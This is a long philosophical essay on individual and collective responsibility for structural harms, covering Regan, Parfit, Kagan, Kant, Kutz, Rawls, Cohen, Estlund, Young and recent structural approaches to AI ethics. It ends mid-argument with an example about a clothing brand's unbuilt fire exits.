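1. be ready to work with anyone else who is willing to produce the best results together;
2. find out who else is willing and understands the situation;
3. find out what everyone else is going to do;
4. identify the best plan for the willing group, given what the others will do;
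5. do his or her part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps, each recognises that the other is willing, and both push. If Poof is unwilling and won't push, Whiff doesn't push either. Suppose eighty of the crowd of 100 are willing and the rest will work alone whatever happens. The best plan is for sixty of the willing to join the project. If only fifty are willing, none should join.

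This is an improvement because it accounts for people who won't cooperate but doesn't excuse those who will. But it requires a great deal of knowledge. Two willing people who each mistook the other for unwilling would both leave their buttons alone. Regan's guarantee wouldn't cover them, because their ignorance would have made them fail at the second step. The eighty people would also have to agree on which sixty should join.

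The reasoning can also become circular. Whiff needs to know whether Poof has correctly identified him as willing to cooperate, which depends partly on whether Whiff has correctly identified Poof. In the most difficult part of his book, Regan gives a procedure that avoids this circle in a finite number of steps. His guarantee also counts only the results of the acts people choose, not any downsides of following the procedure. He regards this as a small defect, but it could be a large one in an emergency.

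In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Max Khan Hayward takes a similar view without requiring one procedure. He argues that altruists who each do what seems best individually often achieve less than they would by acting on "team-reasons", which are reasons to play a part in what the group should do. He thinks utilitarians should treat both individual reasons and team-reasons as fundamental, which leaves a hard choice between them when others may not do their part.

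### Following the best rules

Another solution is to judge rules by their results and then judge acts by the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) traces this idea to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that people should make rules for the good of mankind but let the rules guide their conduct.

For Whiff and Poof, the best rule is "push". If both comply, they get 10. If only Whiff complies, they get 0, and he has made things worse by doing what the rule requires.

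Adding the natural exception, "Push, unless the other person doesn't," does not fix the problem, because if neither pushes, both have still followed the rule and the outcome is again 6. Regan finds that the standard forms of rule-utilitarianism fail because they try to combine both what would be best if everyone complied and what is best given how others actually behave.

A rule may also need to treat people differently. In another of Regan's examples, the outcome is worth 3 if Whiff and Poof both push their buttons, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Their positions are identical, so nothing about the buttons settles which of them should push. If they both followed a rule to push, the outcome would be worth only 3. To get 4, they need something like "the older one pushes", which would work if both knew the rule and who was older. Traffic laws are useful for the same reason, since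 which side of the road people drive on matters less than everyone knowing which side it is.

A rule solves a coordination problem only once people expect each other to follow it. A philosopher who worked out the best rule in private and followed it alone might do no good.

### The harmless torturers

Many structural harms consist of contributions so small that none seems to matter. An example from Parfit begins with a thousand torturers, each of whom turns a switch on his one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end each victim is in severe pain.

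In the second version, which the New Statesman retells, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch on each of the thousand machines once. The thousand victims end up in the same pain as before, but now no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, argues that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. By this principle, if two gunmen shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, both acted wrongly, even though neither made the difference between life and death.

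Parfit rejects a simpler answer, that each person gets an equal share of the total harm or benefit. Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, shows why with an example adapted from Parfit. Five people together save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. The fifth therefore saved nobody, but the share view credits her with saving five lives. It implies that she was right to join the others even if someone else died whom she could have saved.

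Parfit's principle seems right about the torturers, but it gives less help to someone deciding what to do. Kagan points out that even if a group has a duty to act differently, each person is only one member of it. It isn't clear whether individuals inherit the group's duty, or what they should do when it conflicts with their own duties. For example, a torturer could refuse to press the button, which would spare nobody any noticeable pain, or she could press it and keep a post that lets her smuggle out a prisoner. Pressing can be wrong under the principle, but that doesn't determine which option she should choose.

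Kagan prefers to deny that the torturers are harmless. If one victim were asked "Are you in pain?" after each turn of the switch, the answer would be no at the start and yes after a thousand turns. If every turn felt the same as the one before, the answer could never change. So at least one turn must make a noticeable difference, and since no torturer knows which turn it is, each risks making that difference.

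A sceptic could fairly object that the victim's answers aren't proof, because they might change without any sudden change in the pain. Someone who loses hair one strand at a time eventually starts to call himself bald, but it doesn't follow that one strand made the difference. Still, the pain has to increase somewhere between none and agony, and it is hard to see how a thousand increases of exactly zero could add up to agony.

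### One chance in a thousand

The risk of making a difference can be enough to make an act wrong. If an act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering 1,000 units of harm, its expected harm is 1 unit. An act-utilitarian should avoid it unless its expected good is more than 1 unit.

Kagan's main example is buying a chicken. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken's suffering outweighs the buyer's pleasure in eating it. A butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25 orders another crate only after every 25 sales. A customer who has no idea how many others will buy therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is one chicken's suffering, whatever the crate size, because larger crates hold more chickens but are ordered proportionally less often.

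Whether a customer does any harm depends on how many people buy chickens that day, not on being twenty-fifth in the queue. Suppose that the butcher orders one crate for every 25 customers, and 67 people buy chickens in one day, so the butcher orders two crates. If the fiftieth customer had stayed at home, somebody else would have been the fiftieth and the order would have been the same, so no single customer made a difference that day. If exactly 75 people had bought chickens, any one of them could have prevented the order of a third crate by staying away.

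The argument could even apply to the young professionals whose demand for flats helped force Sandy out. Suppose that for every twenty extra buyers, a developer converts a building and evicts twenty households. Each buyer then has a 1 in 20 chance of causing twenty evictions, or an expected harm of one eviction. Buying would carry this expected harm even though nobody could trace Sandy's eviction to a particular buyer.

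Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this kind of calculation goes wrong in real markets. A chicken passes through several businesses before it reaches a customer, and each has some slack. Shops throw away unsold meat and suppliers keep spare stock, so a small fall in sales may never reach the farm. These buffers can make the chance of triggering a change much smaller than Kagan's example suggests. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected harm falls from 1 unit to 0.01. A meal worth 0.1 units of pleasure would then be permissible.

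But buffers can't make every purchase matter that little if a large boycott would work. Suppose that 100,000 people gave up chicken, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing 1,000 units of harm. Together they could expect to prevent only 1,000 units, or 0.01 each. The boycott would be nearly as futile as one person's decision. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the strongest doubts about individual action apply equally to collective action. On that view, there is no conflict between individuals and the group, because both should carry on buying.

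The conflict returns if the chance starts out tiny and grows as more people stop buying. The first few abstainers might then achieve almost nothing, although 100,000 would achieve a great deal. Whether this happens depends on supply chains, not ethics. Critics of expected-utility calculations say that Kagan and the philosopher Alastair Norcross assumed markets were simpler than they are. Norcross maintains that these attacks fail even if the critics are right about markets. The average effect does seem the best guess for a shopper who knows nothing about where the thresholds are, but someone who knew that sales were far from a threshold would have much less reason to abstain. Kagan accepts this, and says his main objection to buying the chicken would disappear if a reliable caller told him that his purchase wouldn't affect the order.

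Even if Kagan is right, a shopper who gives up one chicken can expect to spare about one chicken. That is a good reason to give it up, but doing so leaves the industry almost unchanged.

### Helping without making a difference

Some people take part in collective efforts without expecting to make a difference. Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a voter who sees her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory. If someone points out that one vote almost certainly won't matter, she may say instead that she voted out of civic duty or to express support. Nefsky thinks the vote was real progress, as the voter first believed.

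On Nefsky's account, an act can help to bring about an outcome if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. In Parfit's example, thousands of people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, and thirsty men in a desert will share the water. One pint gives each man only a few drops, but it helps to fill the cart as long as the cart might not be filled, and stops helping once the cart is full.

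This explains why joining an effort that needs more people seems different from joining one that has too many. It also gives people a reason to act even when they don't know exactly where the threshold is.

In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, James Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account doesn't supply the reason she needs. People normally want to help because they want things to go better. If the men will be just as thirsty whether or not someone adds her pint, it is hard to see why she should care that adding it would count as help. This objection seems strong when helping is costly. Someone with one free evening might be able to help a large campaign without making a difference, or visit a lonely neighbour and definitely make a difference. To choose, she needs to know how much each would achieve, not just that both are ways of helping.

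### What if everyone did that?

Immanuel Kant argued instead that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Suppose thousands of factories have chimneys so tall that nobody ever breathes in more than one molecule of poison from any single factory, but together they make many people ill. An owner who keeps polluting on the grounds that his own factory harms nobody could hardly will that every owner do the same, since he has to breathe the air too. By Kant's principle, he should therefore stop, however little difference it makes.

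Smart (1956), drawing on A. K. Stout, separates a causal version of the question "What if everyone did that?" from a hypothetical one. In the causal version, the owner should consider whether his example will encourage others to pollute. This is an ordinary question about consequences, and it may be that nobody will notice. In the hypothetical version, he should consider what would happen if everyone polluted, even if he is certain that they won't. Kant's test is closer to the hypothetical version, although it concerns what a person can consistently will rather than the sum of good and bad results.

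The hypothetical version has the advantage of requiring few facts about other people. The owner doesn't need to find a threshold or predict his rivals' plans. If every owner used the test properly, the air would be clean. But if he alone stops polluting, people will be about as ill as before, and he may lose business to dirtier factories. In the button case, someone who pushed because he could will that everyone push would reduce the result from 6 to 0 if the other person didn't push.

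The test also depends on how people describe their actions. Becoming a dentist isn't wrong, even though nobody would grow food if everyone did it. A sensible principle therefore has to include conditions, such as "Become a dentist if more are needed." But conditions can bring back the original problem. If each owner agrees to stop polluting once most of the others do, they could all follow this principle and keep polluting indefinitely. A Kantian could answer that no reasonable owner would will such a principle when a better one would lead to clean air. That seems right, but the owners would still need some way to start together.

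Universalisation helps even less when the individual choices seem innocent. A family that moves to a suburb for more space, or a professional who wants a shorter commute, acts on a principle that most people would happily let others follow. The family would have to know how the housing market works to see how such choices add up to harm for someone like Sandy.

### Complicity

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* that individuals share responsibility for collective harms because they take part in them. According to Peter Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Kutz challenges two common-sense assumptions, that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and only if they could control whether it happened. Members of a group that does something terrible can often truthfully say that they made no difference and had no control.

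Kutz's alternative is the Complicity Principle. As Pauer-Studer (2018) sets it out, we are accountable for what others do when we "intentionally participate in the wrong they do or harm they cause". We are accountable for what the group does together, however little difference each of us makes. One of Kutz's cases is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind. On Kutz's view, each is accountable for the destruction because each joined the raid knowingly.

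This principle explains well why "it would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse. A participant is still answerable for his part, which gives him a reason to withdraw. Withdrawing can improve his own conduct without making the victims any safer, because his commander may replace him. Refusing to take part changes the structure only if participants are hard to replace or many refuse at once, as in a strike.

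Kutz's principle also fits organised projects better than markets. Airmen on a raid share a plan, but the people who buy flats in Sandy's city don't plan to displace anyone, and most would be sorry to learn that they had. It is hard to say what they are intentionally participating in beyond buying a home. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, calls the principle an attractive starting point but argues for expanding it. An expanded principle could cover more people, but it would need a limit, because almost everyone takes part in a housing market.

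### What people need to know about one another

If everyone followed act-utilitarianism, nobody would exploit tenants or knowingly sell a dangerous product for profit, and prisoner's dilemmas would disappear. The remaining harm would come mostly from ignorance and poor coordination. People often don't know what others will do, and goodwill can't change that. *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* argues that without some knowledge of how others are likely to act, the principle of utility "can tell me nothing useful about what I should do".

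The theories differ in the knowledge they require:

| Approach | What a person needs to know about others |
|---|---|
| Act-utilitarianism | What they will do, or how likely they are to do it |
| Regan's co-operative utilitarianism | Who is willing and able to cooperate, and what the rest will do |
| Following the best rules | Which rules they know and will follow |
| Kagan's threshold argument | How likely it is that one more act will tip the total |
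| Nefsky's account of helping | Whether the effort might still fail for lack of people |
| Kant's test | Very little, except to predict whether passing it will do any good |
| Kutz's Complicity Principle | What they are doing together, and whether they intend to take part |

Individuals can't easily find out most of this. A shopper doesn't know how many chickens a butcher has sold, and a bus company may not know what a housing association is planning. People can also misjudge each other's motives, so each may hold back even though their neighbours would gladly have joined in.

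An institution can sometimes easily provide the missing knowledge. In Regan's crowd of 100, someone could organise a pledge that binds nobody until 60 people have signed. Each person could then sign without having to guess who else was willing or risk giving up 1 unit for nothing. A city planner could likewise approve the flats and the bus route together. Both measures are structural interventions because they change what people can safely do, even though everyone already wanted to do the right thing.

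## Does ethics already contain a theory of just institutions?

Which pledge schemes, planning offices and taxes a society should have is also a moral question. A defender of ethics can therefore object that ethics has covered social structures all along, because political philosophers have judged institutions since Plato. The work of John Rawls shows that much of this objection is right.

### Rawls on the basic structure

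In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that justice applies first to the *basic structure* of society. This is how major institutions, such as the constitution, property law, the economy and the family, fit together and divide rights, duties and advantages. He asked what principles people would choose for these institutions if they didn't know what their place in society would be. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, and would accept economic inequalities only if the better positions were open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities benefited the worst-off as much as possible. Philosophers call this last condition the *difference principle*.

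Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, identifies two reasons Rawls gave for starting with institutions. They profoundly affect people's life chances, and fair dealings between individuals can add up to an unfair result. Suppose that parents who own homes help their children buy homes. None of them treats anyone unfairly, but after a few generations the children of tenants may be unable to buy. Rawls wanted institutions to keep correcting for this, for instance by taxing inheritance, so that people could pursue their own aims within the rules without having to work out the combined effect of everybody's choices.

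Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* contained an idea very close to structurally enabled harm decades before anyone applied that idea to AI. The book is one of the best-known works in ethics, and it shows that the field does not deal only with individual conduct.

Rawls offers less guidance to a person who works inside a flawed institution. Imagine an engineer who maintains the software that a welfare agency uses to decide whose benefits to stop, and the software is often wrong. On Rawls's view, she has a duty to support just institutions and to help create them where they don't exist, as long as this doesn't require too great a sacrifice. So she should report the errors and support a better appeals system, but she doesn't have to give up her career to do so. Rawls mostly assumed that everyone would comply with the principles of justice, and he described what the agency should be like more fully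 than what she should do while it falls short.

### Cohen on personal choices

G. A. Cohen replied, most fully in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), that a society with just rules can still be unjust because of how people behave under them. His main argument is about pay.

Suppose a surgeon and a cleaner each earn 10. If the surgeon could earn 20, she would work longer hours, and the extra output would raise the cleaner's pay to 12. The difference principle favours this, because the cleaner gets 12 instead of 10. But together they now earn 32, so they could each have 16 if the surgeon were willing to work the longer hours for that much. The inequality is necessary only because she is unwilling. Cohen thought that a surgeon who really accepted the difference principle would not hold out for more, although he allowed people some room to put their own interests first. A just society therefore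 needs a just *ethos*, a shared sense of justice that guides everyday choices, as well as just rules.

Cohen also thought that Rawls could not clearly define what the basic structure includes. Many families expect daughters to do more housework than sons, though no law requires it. If the basic structure includes only what the law enforces, it leaves out customs that profoundly affect people's lives. If it includes those customs, justice must also apply to the personal choices that keep them going.

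The philosopher Andrew Williams defended Rawls by arguing that principles of justice should be public rules, so that people can check whether others follow them. Nobody can easily check whether a surgeon needs higher pay or only wants it. This is a good reason for the law to leave her salary alone, but it doesn't show that she is acting justly when she asks for more.

Cohen would ask more of the welfare engineer than Rawls does. He would also have her consider how much pay she demands and whether she tests her work less carefully because poor claimants rarely complain. But competition limits what an ethos can achieve. In his chapter for Browne and McKeown, Wolff uses Marx's example of a producer who pays workers above the market rate and will probably go out of business. Similarly, if the welfare agency buys its software from the cheapest supplier, a supplier that pays for careful testing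 could lose the contract. That supplier's ethos would protect claimants only if its rivals shared it or the agency chose suppliers differently.

### Murphy on institutions and individuals

In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998), the legal philosopher Liam Murphy asked whether the same fundamental moral principles apply to institutions and individuals. He called the view that they do *monism* and its denial *dualism*. Rawls was a dualist, since he did not expect individuals to apply the difference principle to their own lives. Act-utilitarianism is monist because it judges laws and individual actions by the same standard.

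Murphy defended monism. He saw institutions as tools for doing what justice requires, and asked why people should have a duty to promote just institutions but not the ends those institutions serve. Suppose the engineer could spend her evenings either campaigning for an appeals law that has no chance of passing or helping claimants fill in their appeal forms. A theory on which her only duty is to promote just institutions seems to favour the campaign. On Murphy's view, she should help with the forms, because the law's purpose is to help claimants.

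That seems right when reform is hopeless. But the engineer may not know whether it is, and a thousand people who each judged it hopeless could all be wrong, like the crowd in Regan's example who all stay at home. Monism also loses one advantage of Rawls's approach, under which people can mostly get on with their lives if the institutions are working.

### Can a structure be wrong if nobody did wrong?

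In 1971, a synod of Catholic bishops described the unjust structures of the modern world as a matter of sin. Pope John Paul II later accepted that social structures could be sinful, but insisted that individuals were responsible. Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, takes up the secular version of their disagreement, asking what makes a structure unjust, and not merely unfortunate, if no agent acted wrongly.

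The difference matters to the people affected, because someone who suffers an injustice can reasonably feel resentment or indignation. Estlund argues that a structure considered apart from its causes can't justify resentment, since a natural disaster could have produced the same structure. For instance, a hurricane that destroyed the cheap flats near Sandy's job might leave her with the same choices as years of lawful buying and selling did, and nobody could reasonably resent the hurricane. So if her situation is wrong and not just bad, something about its causes must make it so.

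One answer is that more people are at fault than it seems. Young showed that the obvious suspects in Sandy's story could be innocent, but Estlund points out that she said little about politicians, lobbyists, voters or people who didn't vote. People can be at fault for omissions, carelessness and things they did long ago. If a builder ignores the safety code and the building collapses decades later, he has wronged the people it kills, even if he has died by then. A council that banned cheap flats in the 1950s to keep poor families out might have wronged Sandy in the same way.

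This probably accounts for much structural injustice, but it may not cover every case. In *Rage Against the Machine*, Collins describes an example from the 2024 version of Estlund's paper. A patient will die unless one doctor cuts him open and another stitches him up. Both doctors refuse because they are racists and the patient is Black. Since cutting without stitching would be useless, each doctor's refusal excuses the other's, much as Whiff was right not to push his button when Poof wasn't pushing his. The doctors' attitudes are wrong, but it is hard to say which act was wrong. Collins doubts that this counts as structural injustice unless the doctors' social positions pushed them towards refusing.

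Collins's own answer is that people can rightly resent the structure itself. On this account, a structure is a network of roles and the relations between them, and it is made up of people roughly as a machine is made up of parts. It can outlast any of the people in it, but only if others take their places and keep it going. The comparison with a hurricane fails because a hurricane isn't made of people. Anger at a structure can also serve many of the purposes of blame, such as changing the moral outlook of the people who fill its roles, without treating each of them as a culprit. Collins thinks such anger is warranted when it serves those purposes.

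But serving the purposes of blame isn't enough to make anger warranted. A crowd that punishes an innocent man may teach onlookers a sound moral lesson, but its anger at him is still unwarranted. Collins could reply that a structure, unlike the innocent man, has the features that people are angry about. This is fair, but it depends on those features being wrong and not merely bad, which is what Estlund asked her to show.

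Others locate the wrong in features of the structure that can't be found by examining one person's acts. Sankaran (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Tyranny of the Scales*, argues that some morally important features of society arise only on a large scale. He cites historical cases in which people had similar motives but different institutions led to morally different outcomes. Wolff suggests that a structural harm is more likely to be unjust if it falls on people who are already disadvantaged, or if it upsets plans that people had good reason to rely on. For example, a family might move to an area because of its bus service, only for the operator to cut the route at short notice.

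Wolff's signs are the most useful of these answers for deciding which harms to deal with first, because an official can look for them without finding a culprit. They don't fully solve Estlund's puzzle, since he could accept that the family is badly off and still ask whom or what they should resent. Estlund was still asking in a 2025 talk, *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?* The puzzle affects what victims can demand and from whom, but, as with Wolff's wood smoke, people can work to prevent the harm before solving it.

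### From principles to design

AI ethicists have been slower than political philosophers to address institutions. They began mostly with lists of principles, such as privacy, fairness and transparency, which companies, governments and professional bodies published in large numbers. In *Why putting artificial intelligence ethics into practice is not enough* (2025), Wang and Blok collect the usual complaints that the principles are too abstract to apply, that hardly anyone enforces them, and that some companies use them to fend off regulation, which critics call "ethics washing".

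In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, changes what software developers decide. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers how they would respond to 11 short scenarios that raised ethical problems. They told some participants to consider the code when answering, and observed no effect when they compared those answers with a control group's.

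The result counts against the idea that showing developers a code is enough to improve their decisions. It is weaker evidence about codes in general, because a study of 168 people can miss a small effect, and answers to invented scenarios may differ from what people do at work, where a code might give someone the confidence to object. The experiment also didn't test a code that an employer enforces. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined earlier studies of unethical choices at work in many kinds of organisation. After accounting for other features of the workplace, it found that merely having a code made no detectable difference, but people made fewer unethical choices where employers enforced one. Such studies can't easily separate the effect of enforcement from the effects of other differences between companies that enforce their codes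 and those that don't. Still, the pattern makes sense, because enforcement adds consequences for bad decisions.

Developers may also agree with a principle but be unable to act on it. Ruster's review of research on responsible AI in organisations lists lack of power to act and organisational culture among four common barriers, and reading a code of ethics does not remove either of these.

Many researchers responded to the weakness of principles by trying to build ethics into products. In an approach called Ethics by Design, a team starts with values, translates them into system requirements, and decides how to meet those requirements at each stage of development. For the welfare software, "fairness" might become a requirement that wrongful stops be equally common across ethnic groups, and then a test the team runs before each release.

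Wang and Blok think this is necessary but can hide larger problems. They borrow the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of a birdcage. Someone who looks at one wire at a time can't see why the bird doesn't fly around it, because the wires trap the bird only in combination. Similarly, a team could remove bias from the welfare software's data, get its privacy settings right and explain its decisions clearly, and the agency could still make benefits too hard to claim.

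Consulting the people affected may not help if the questions are too narrow. Smallholder farmers have told researchers at stakeholder meetings that they feel powerless about AI and must adopt it or fall behind. Designers tend to set such worries aside because the worries don't concern a particular product or match any value on the list.

### The structural turn

Some writers on AI ethics now start from the institutions and industries in which people use AI, a change often called the *structural turn*. They disagree about what should replace the narrower approach.

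Gabriel applies Rawls directly. Courts, welfare agencies and lenders belong to the basic structure, and many of them now use AI to make or guide decisions, so the principles of justice apply to those uses of AI too. This has several consequences for the welfare agency:

- It would have to test the software before using it and explain the results in plain language. A private aim, such as the supplier's profit, could not justify using it.
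- Its rules would have to apply evenly to everyone, and claimants might have a basic right to protection from intrusive surveillance.
- Ignoring race and sex at the moment of decision would not be enough. The agency should also try to reduce the effect of unequal starting points.
- The system should do more for the worst-off than any alternative design would.

The last of these is very demanding, since software that improved on the old system could still fail if a better design were available. Gabriel also acknowledges that treating individuals consistently may conflict with achieving similar outcomes for different groups. But this is a real theory of just institutions for AI, and the engineer can use it to criticise software that does exactly what the agency asked for.

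Wang and Blok instead sort problems into four levels: the product, the organisation, social and political structures, and people's basic assumptions about the world. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook's handling of personal data was a product problem, while regaining public trust was an organisational one. Sorting problems this way could stop a team from treating every problem as a software fault. But Wang and Blok also claim, without showing it, that patching individual policies can't solve structural problems. DARPA reshaped speech research with one funding policy, which suggests that a single policy can sometimes change a structure.

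They are also quick to identify causes. They suggest that the farmers' sense of powerlessness may reflect "datafication", the conversion of everyday life into data. Debt, falling crop prices or a few dominant buyers could also make farmers feel powerless. If the main cause is debt, a ban on collecting farm data might do little to help.

Rainer Mühlhoff goes furthest in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, the conclusion of his 2025 book *The Ethics of AI*. He argues that before making moral judgements, ethicists should ask who profits from a technology and how people came to see it as natural. He thinks the important moral questions about AI are political, such as whether a society wants to allow certain companies to build a system that affects everyone. In his view, companies are the actors that most need aligning, and aligning them means regulating them.

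He is right that these questions belong in ethics, and they are easy to miss when a company pays for the ethical advice. He is less fair to people who look for bias in AI systems, whose work he describes as mostly a free service to industry. Obermeyer and colleagues did that kind of work on the hospital algorithm, and patients stood to gain from it as well as the industry. His claim that seeing structures is mainly a matter of adopting a critical stance also has a problem. A critical stance may lead someone to suspect that an industry's business model causes a harm, but whether it does is a question of fact, which a critical person can get wrong.

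### What a theory of justice leaves open

A theory of justice can identify what is wrong with an arrangement and set a standard for reform, but it doesn't reveal what keeps the arrangement going or which change would work. Suppose the welfare agency wrongly stops the benefits of 1,000 people a year. Rawls, Cohen and Murphy could all condemn this, and so could Gabriel. But there are several possible explanations:

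| What keeps the wrongful stops going | What might reduce them |
|---|---|
| The software misreads irregular wages as fraud | A better model |
| The agency keeps the money it saves by closing cases | A new budget rule |
| Letters go to old addresses, so people miss the deadline to reply | A longer deadline and a phone call |

All three are equally unjust to a claimant who can't pay her rent. But a better model wouldn't fix the letters, and if the agency profits from closing cases, its managers might find other reasons to close them. Philosophers could settle every dispute about the difference principle and still choose the wrong remedy, because choosing well also requires evidence about causes.

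Structures often last for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone defends them as just. Wolff suggests that they drift in favour of the powerful, even if nobody plans it, because influential people notice when a practice's side effects hurt them and get it changed, while a practice that hurts only people without influence tends to stay. Sally Haslanger, in another chapter of the same book, adds that people go along with existing practices because others will understand what they are doing, because those practices give some people the power to maintain them, and because physical conditions are hard to change. In a 2024 lecture, *Social Structures as a Site for Injustice*, she argues that a common philosophical picture of society is inadequate for understanding structural injustice, and that philosophers need social theory.

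Rawls's theory already uses social science, so a Rawlsian could object that this draws the line too sharply. The people who choose principles in his thought experiment know general facts about economics and psychology, and he rejected principles that people could not keep living by. But economists and psychologists have to discover those facts, and the agency can't learn from general facts whether its letters are going to the wrong addresses.

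Empirical research on institutions also depends on ethics. A study might show that a new budget rule would halve wrongful stops and let some fraud go undetected, but deciding how much fraud is worth tolerating so that an honest claimant can pay her rent requires an ethical judgment.

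## Who is responsible when no one is to blame?

Even if researchers knew which change would help someone like Sandy, somebody would still have to make it. People usually decide who should act by finding out who caused the harm. In Sandy's case, they would find either nobody or everyone who bought, sold, lent or rented in her city. Young spent her last years working on another way to decide who should act, and much of the philosophical debate about responsibility for unjust structures now starts from her work.

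### Finding someone at fault

The *liability model* holds an agent responsible for a harm by tracing it to that agent's fault. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, a court asks whether his driving caused the injury, whether he acted freely, and whether he knew or should have known of the danger. If so, he owes compensation and may deserve punishment. Courts can treat a company the same way.

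Young thought that every legal system needs this model, but that it fails when a harm comes from many lawful acts. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she says that an agent is liable only if the harm would have been absent or smaller without that agent's actions. Suppose 5,000 people buy flats in the centre of Sandy's city over ten years. If any one of them had not bought, Sandy would probably still have lost her home, so hardly anyone is liable under the model. A city that relied on the model alone would have to pick a scapegoat or treat her eviction as bad luck.

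Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli defend the liability model in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. They note that the law often doesn't use Young's test. If Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join, both are liable, just as both of Parfit's gunmen acted wrongly. Holding one party liable also doesn't release the others from liability. They add that Young often conflates whether someone deserves blame with whether she should bear some of the cost of putting things right.

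In their version of the model, people are liable if they help to sustain unjust rules and could find out about reforms that would do a lot of good without great sacrifice on their part. This answers Young's objection, but it also makes many shoppers and voters in rich countries liable, and they are roughly the people Young had in mind. The main remaining disagreement is whether it matters who failed to act in the past.

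### Shirts and sweatshops

Young's main example was the clothing industry. A shopper buys a cheap shirt from a retailer. The retailer bought it from a brand, which ordered it from a factory abroad where people work long hours for low pay in dangerous conditions. The brand wants fast delivery and low prices, and a factory owner who doubled wages might lose the order to a rival. Activists asked shoppers and universities to help change this, and many felt they should, even though buying a shirt doesn't seem wrong.

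In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2006) argues for a *social connection model*, under which everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change those processes. In a global supply chain, that includes the shopper, the retailer, the brand, the factory owner and often their governments. Their responsibility extends across national borders because the supply chain does.

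Young lists five ways in which this kind of responsibility differs from liability. It doesn't single out culprits, so a factory owner's guilt doesn't absolve the brand. Normal conditions, such as the practice of giving the order to the cheapest bidder, are also open to judgment, whereas a court usually takes them for granted and looks for a departure from them. It looks forward more than backward, because most contributors have done nothing that deserves punishment and the factories are still running. The responsibility is shared, since no shopper can work out which part of which worker's hardship came from her shirt. And people can fulfill it only by acting together, because one shopper who stops buying shirts doesn't change the industry.

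A shared responsibility need not be an equal one. In her book, Young gives four considerations that people can use to work out their own part:

- *Power* is the ability to influence the process. A brand that places large orders has far more of it than a shopper.
- *Privilege* means benefiting from the injustice. Well-off shoppers get cheap clothes and can usually afford to change their habits.
- *Interest* means having something to gain from change. The workers have the most to gain, so Young thinks that they share the responsibility too.
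- *Collective ability* is the ability to draw on an existing group. A university's students, unions and purchasing office can act together more easily than strangers can.

Power and an interest in change don't always go together. Factory workers have a strong interest in change but little power, while a brand has a lot of power but an interest in leaving things alone if cheap labour is good for its profits. Young gives no formula for weighing the two. She doesn't blame workers for their own exploitation, but she does give them a responsibility to end it, which may sound harsh. Her reason is that reformers who leave workers out may get the reform wrong.

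### Is the connection too loose?

Young never defined "connection". *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) finds three possible meanings in her work and a problem with each. An "existential" connection doesn't fit her claim that responsibility comes from what people do. Dependence on the injustice, as when a retailer relies on cheap labour, can't be the only kind of connection if the victims are responsible too. The third meaning is causal, but it is hard to say that any individual causes a structural injustice.

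One way around the last problem is a causal test that some lawyers use, which Barry and Ferracioli mention as one thing Young could have meant. An act counts as a contribution if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Suppose a sweatshop needs 1,000 orders to stay open and gets 1,200. No single order keeps it open, but each order belongs to a group of exactly 1,000 that would have been just enough to keep the sweatshop open, so every customer contributed.

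This makes the connection precise, but it includes almost everyone. The same shopper contributes to the industries that make her phone, her coffee and her furniture. If she gave one hour a week to each of fifty supply chains, she would have more than a full-time job. Young answers, as Risse reports it, that people have some discretion over how much to do, although others may criticise them for doing too little or for choosing something useless. That keeps the demands bearable, but it gives an ordinary shopper very little guidance on what to do.

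Wolff is sympathetic to Young but wary of how people use her ideas, and he doubts that collective action is the only way to meet the responsibility. One person can run a social-media campaign or publish a satirical cartoon, and people with little power have long resisted by dragging their feet or pretending not to understand. He seems right. Young's claim is more plausible if it means that structures usually change only when individual efforts add up to a collective one.

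Smyth argues that Young's model neglects the part emotions play in moral life. Guilt and anger get people to act, and a theory on which shoppers have done nothing wrong loses much of that motivation. Young worried that blaming a few agents would make everyone else feel excused. Barry and Ferracioli reply that the campaign against sweatshops succeeded partly because it blamed companies like Nike, and that this drew ordinary customers in. They offer no measurements, and other campaigns may have gone differently, but the example shows that blaming a few agents doesn't always make others feel excused.

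### What if people never get round to it?

Suppose that in 2027 a clothing brand could easily pay for fire exits in its suppliers' factories, but does nothing. By 2030 it has still done nothing, and forty workers have died in fires. If responsibility is only forward-looking, then in 2030, as in 2027, the brand ought to help pay for the exits, but nobody may blame it for the three years it did nothing.

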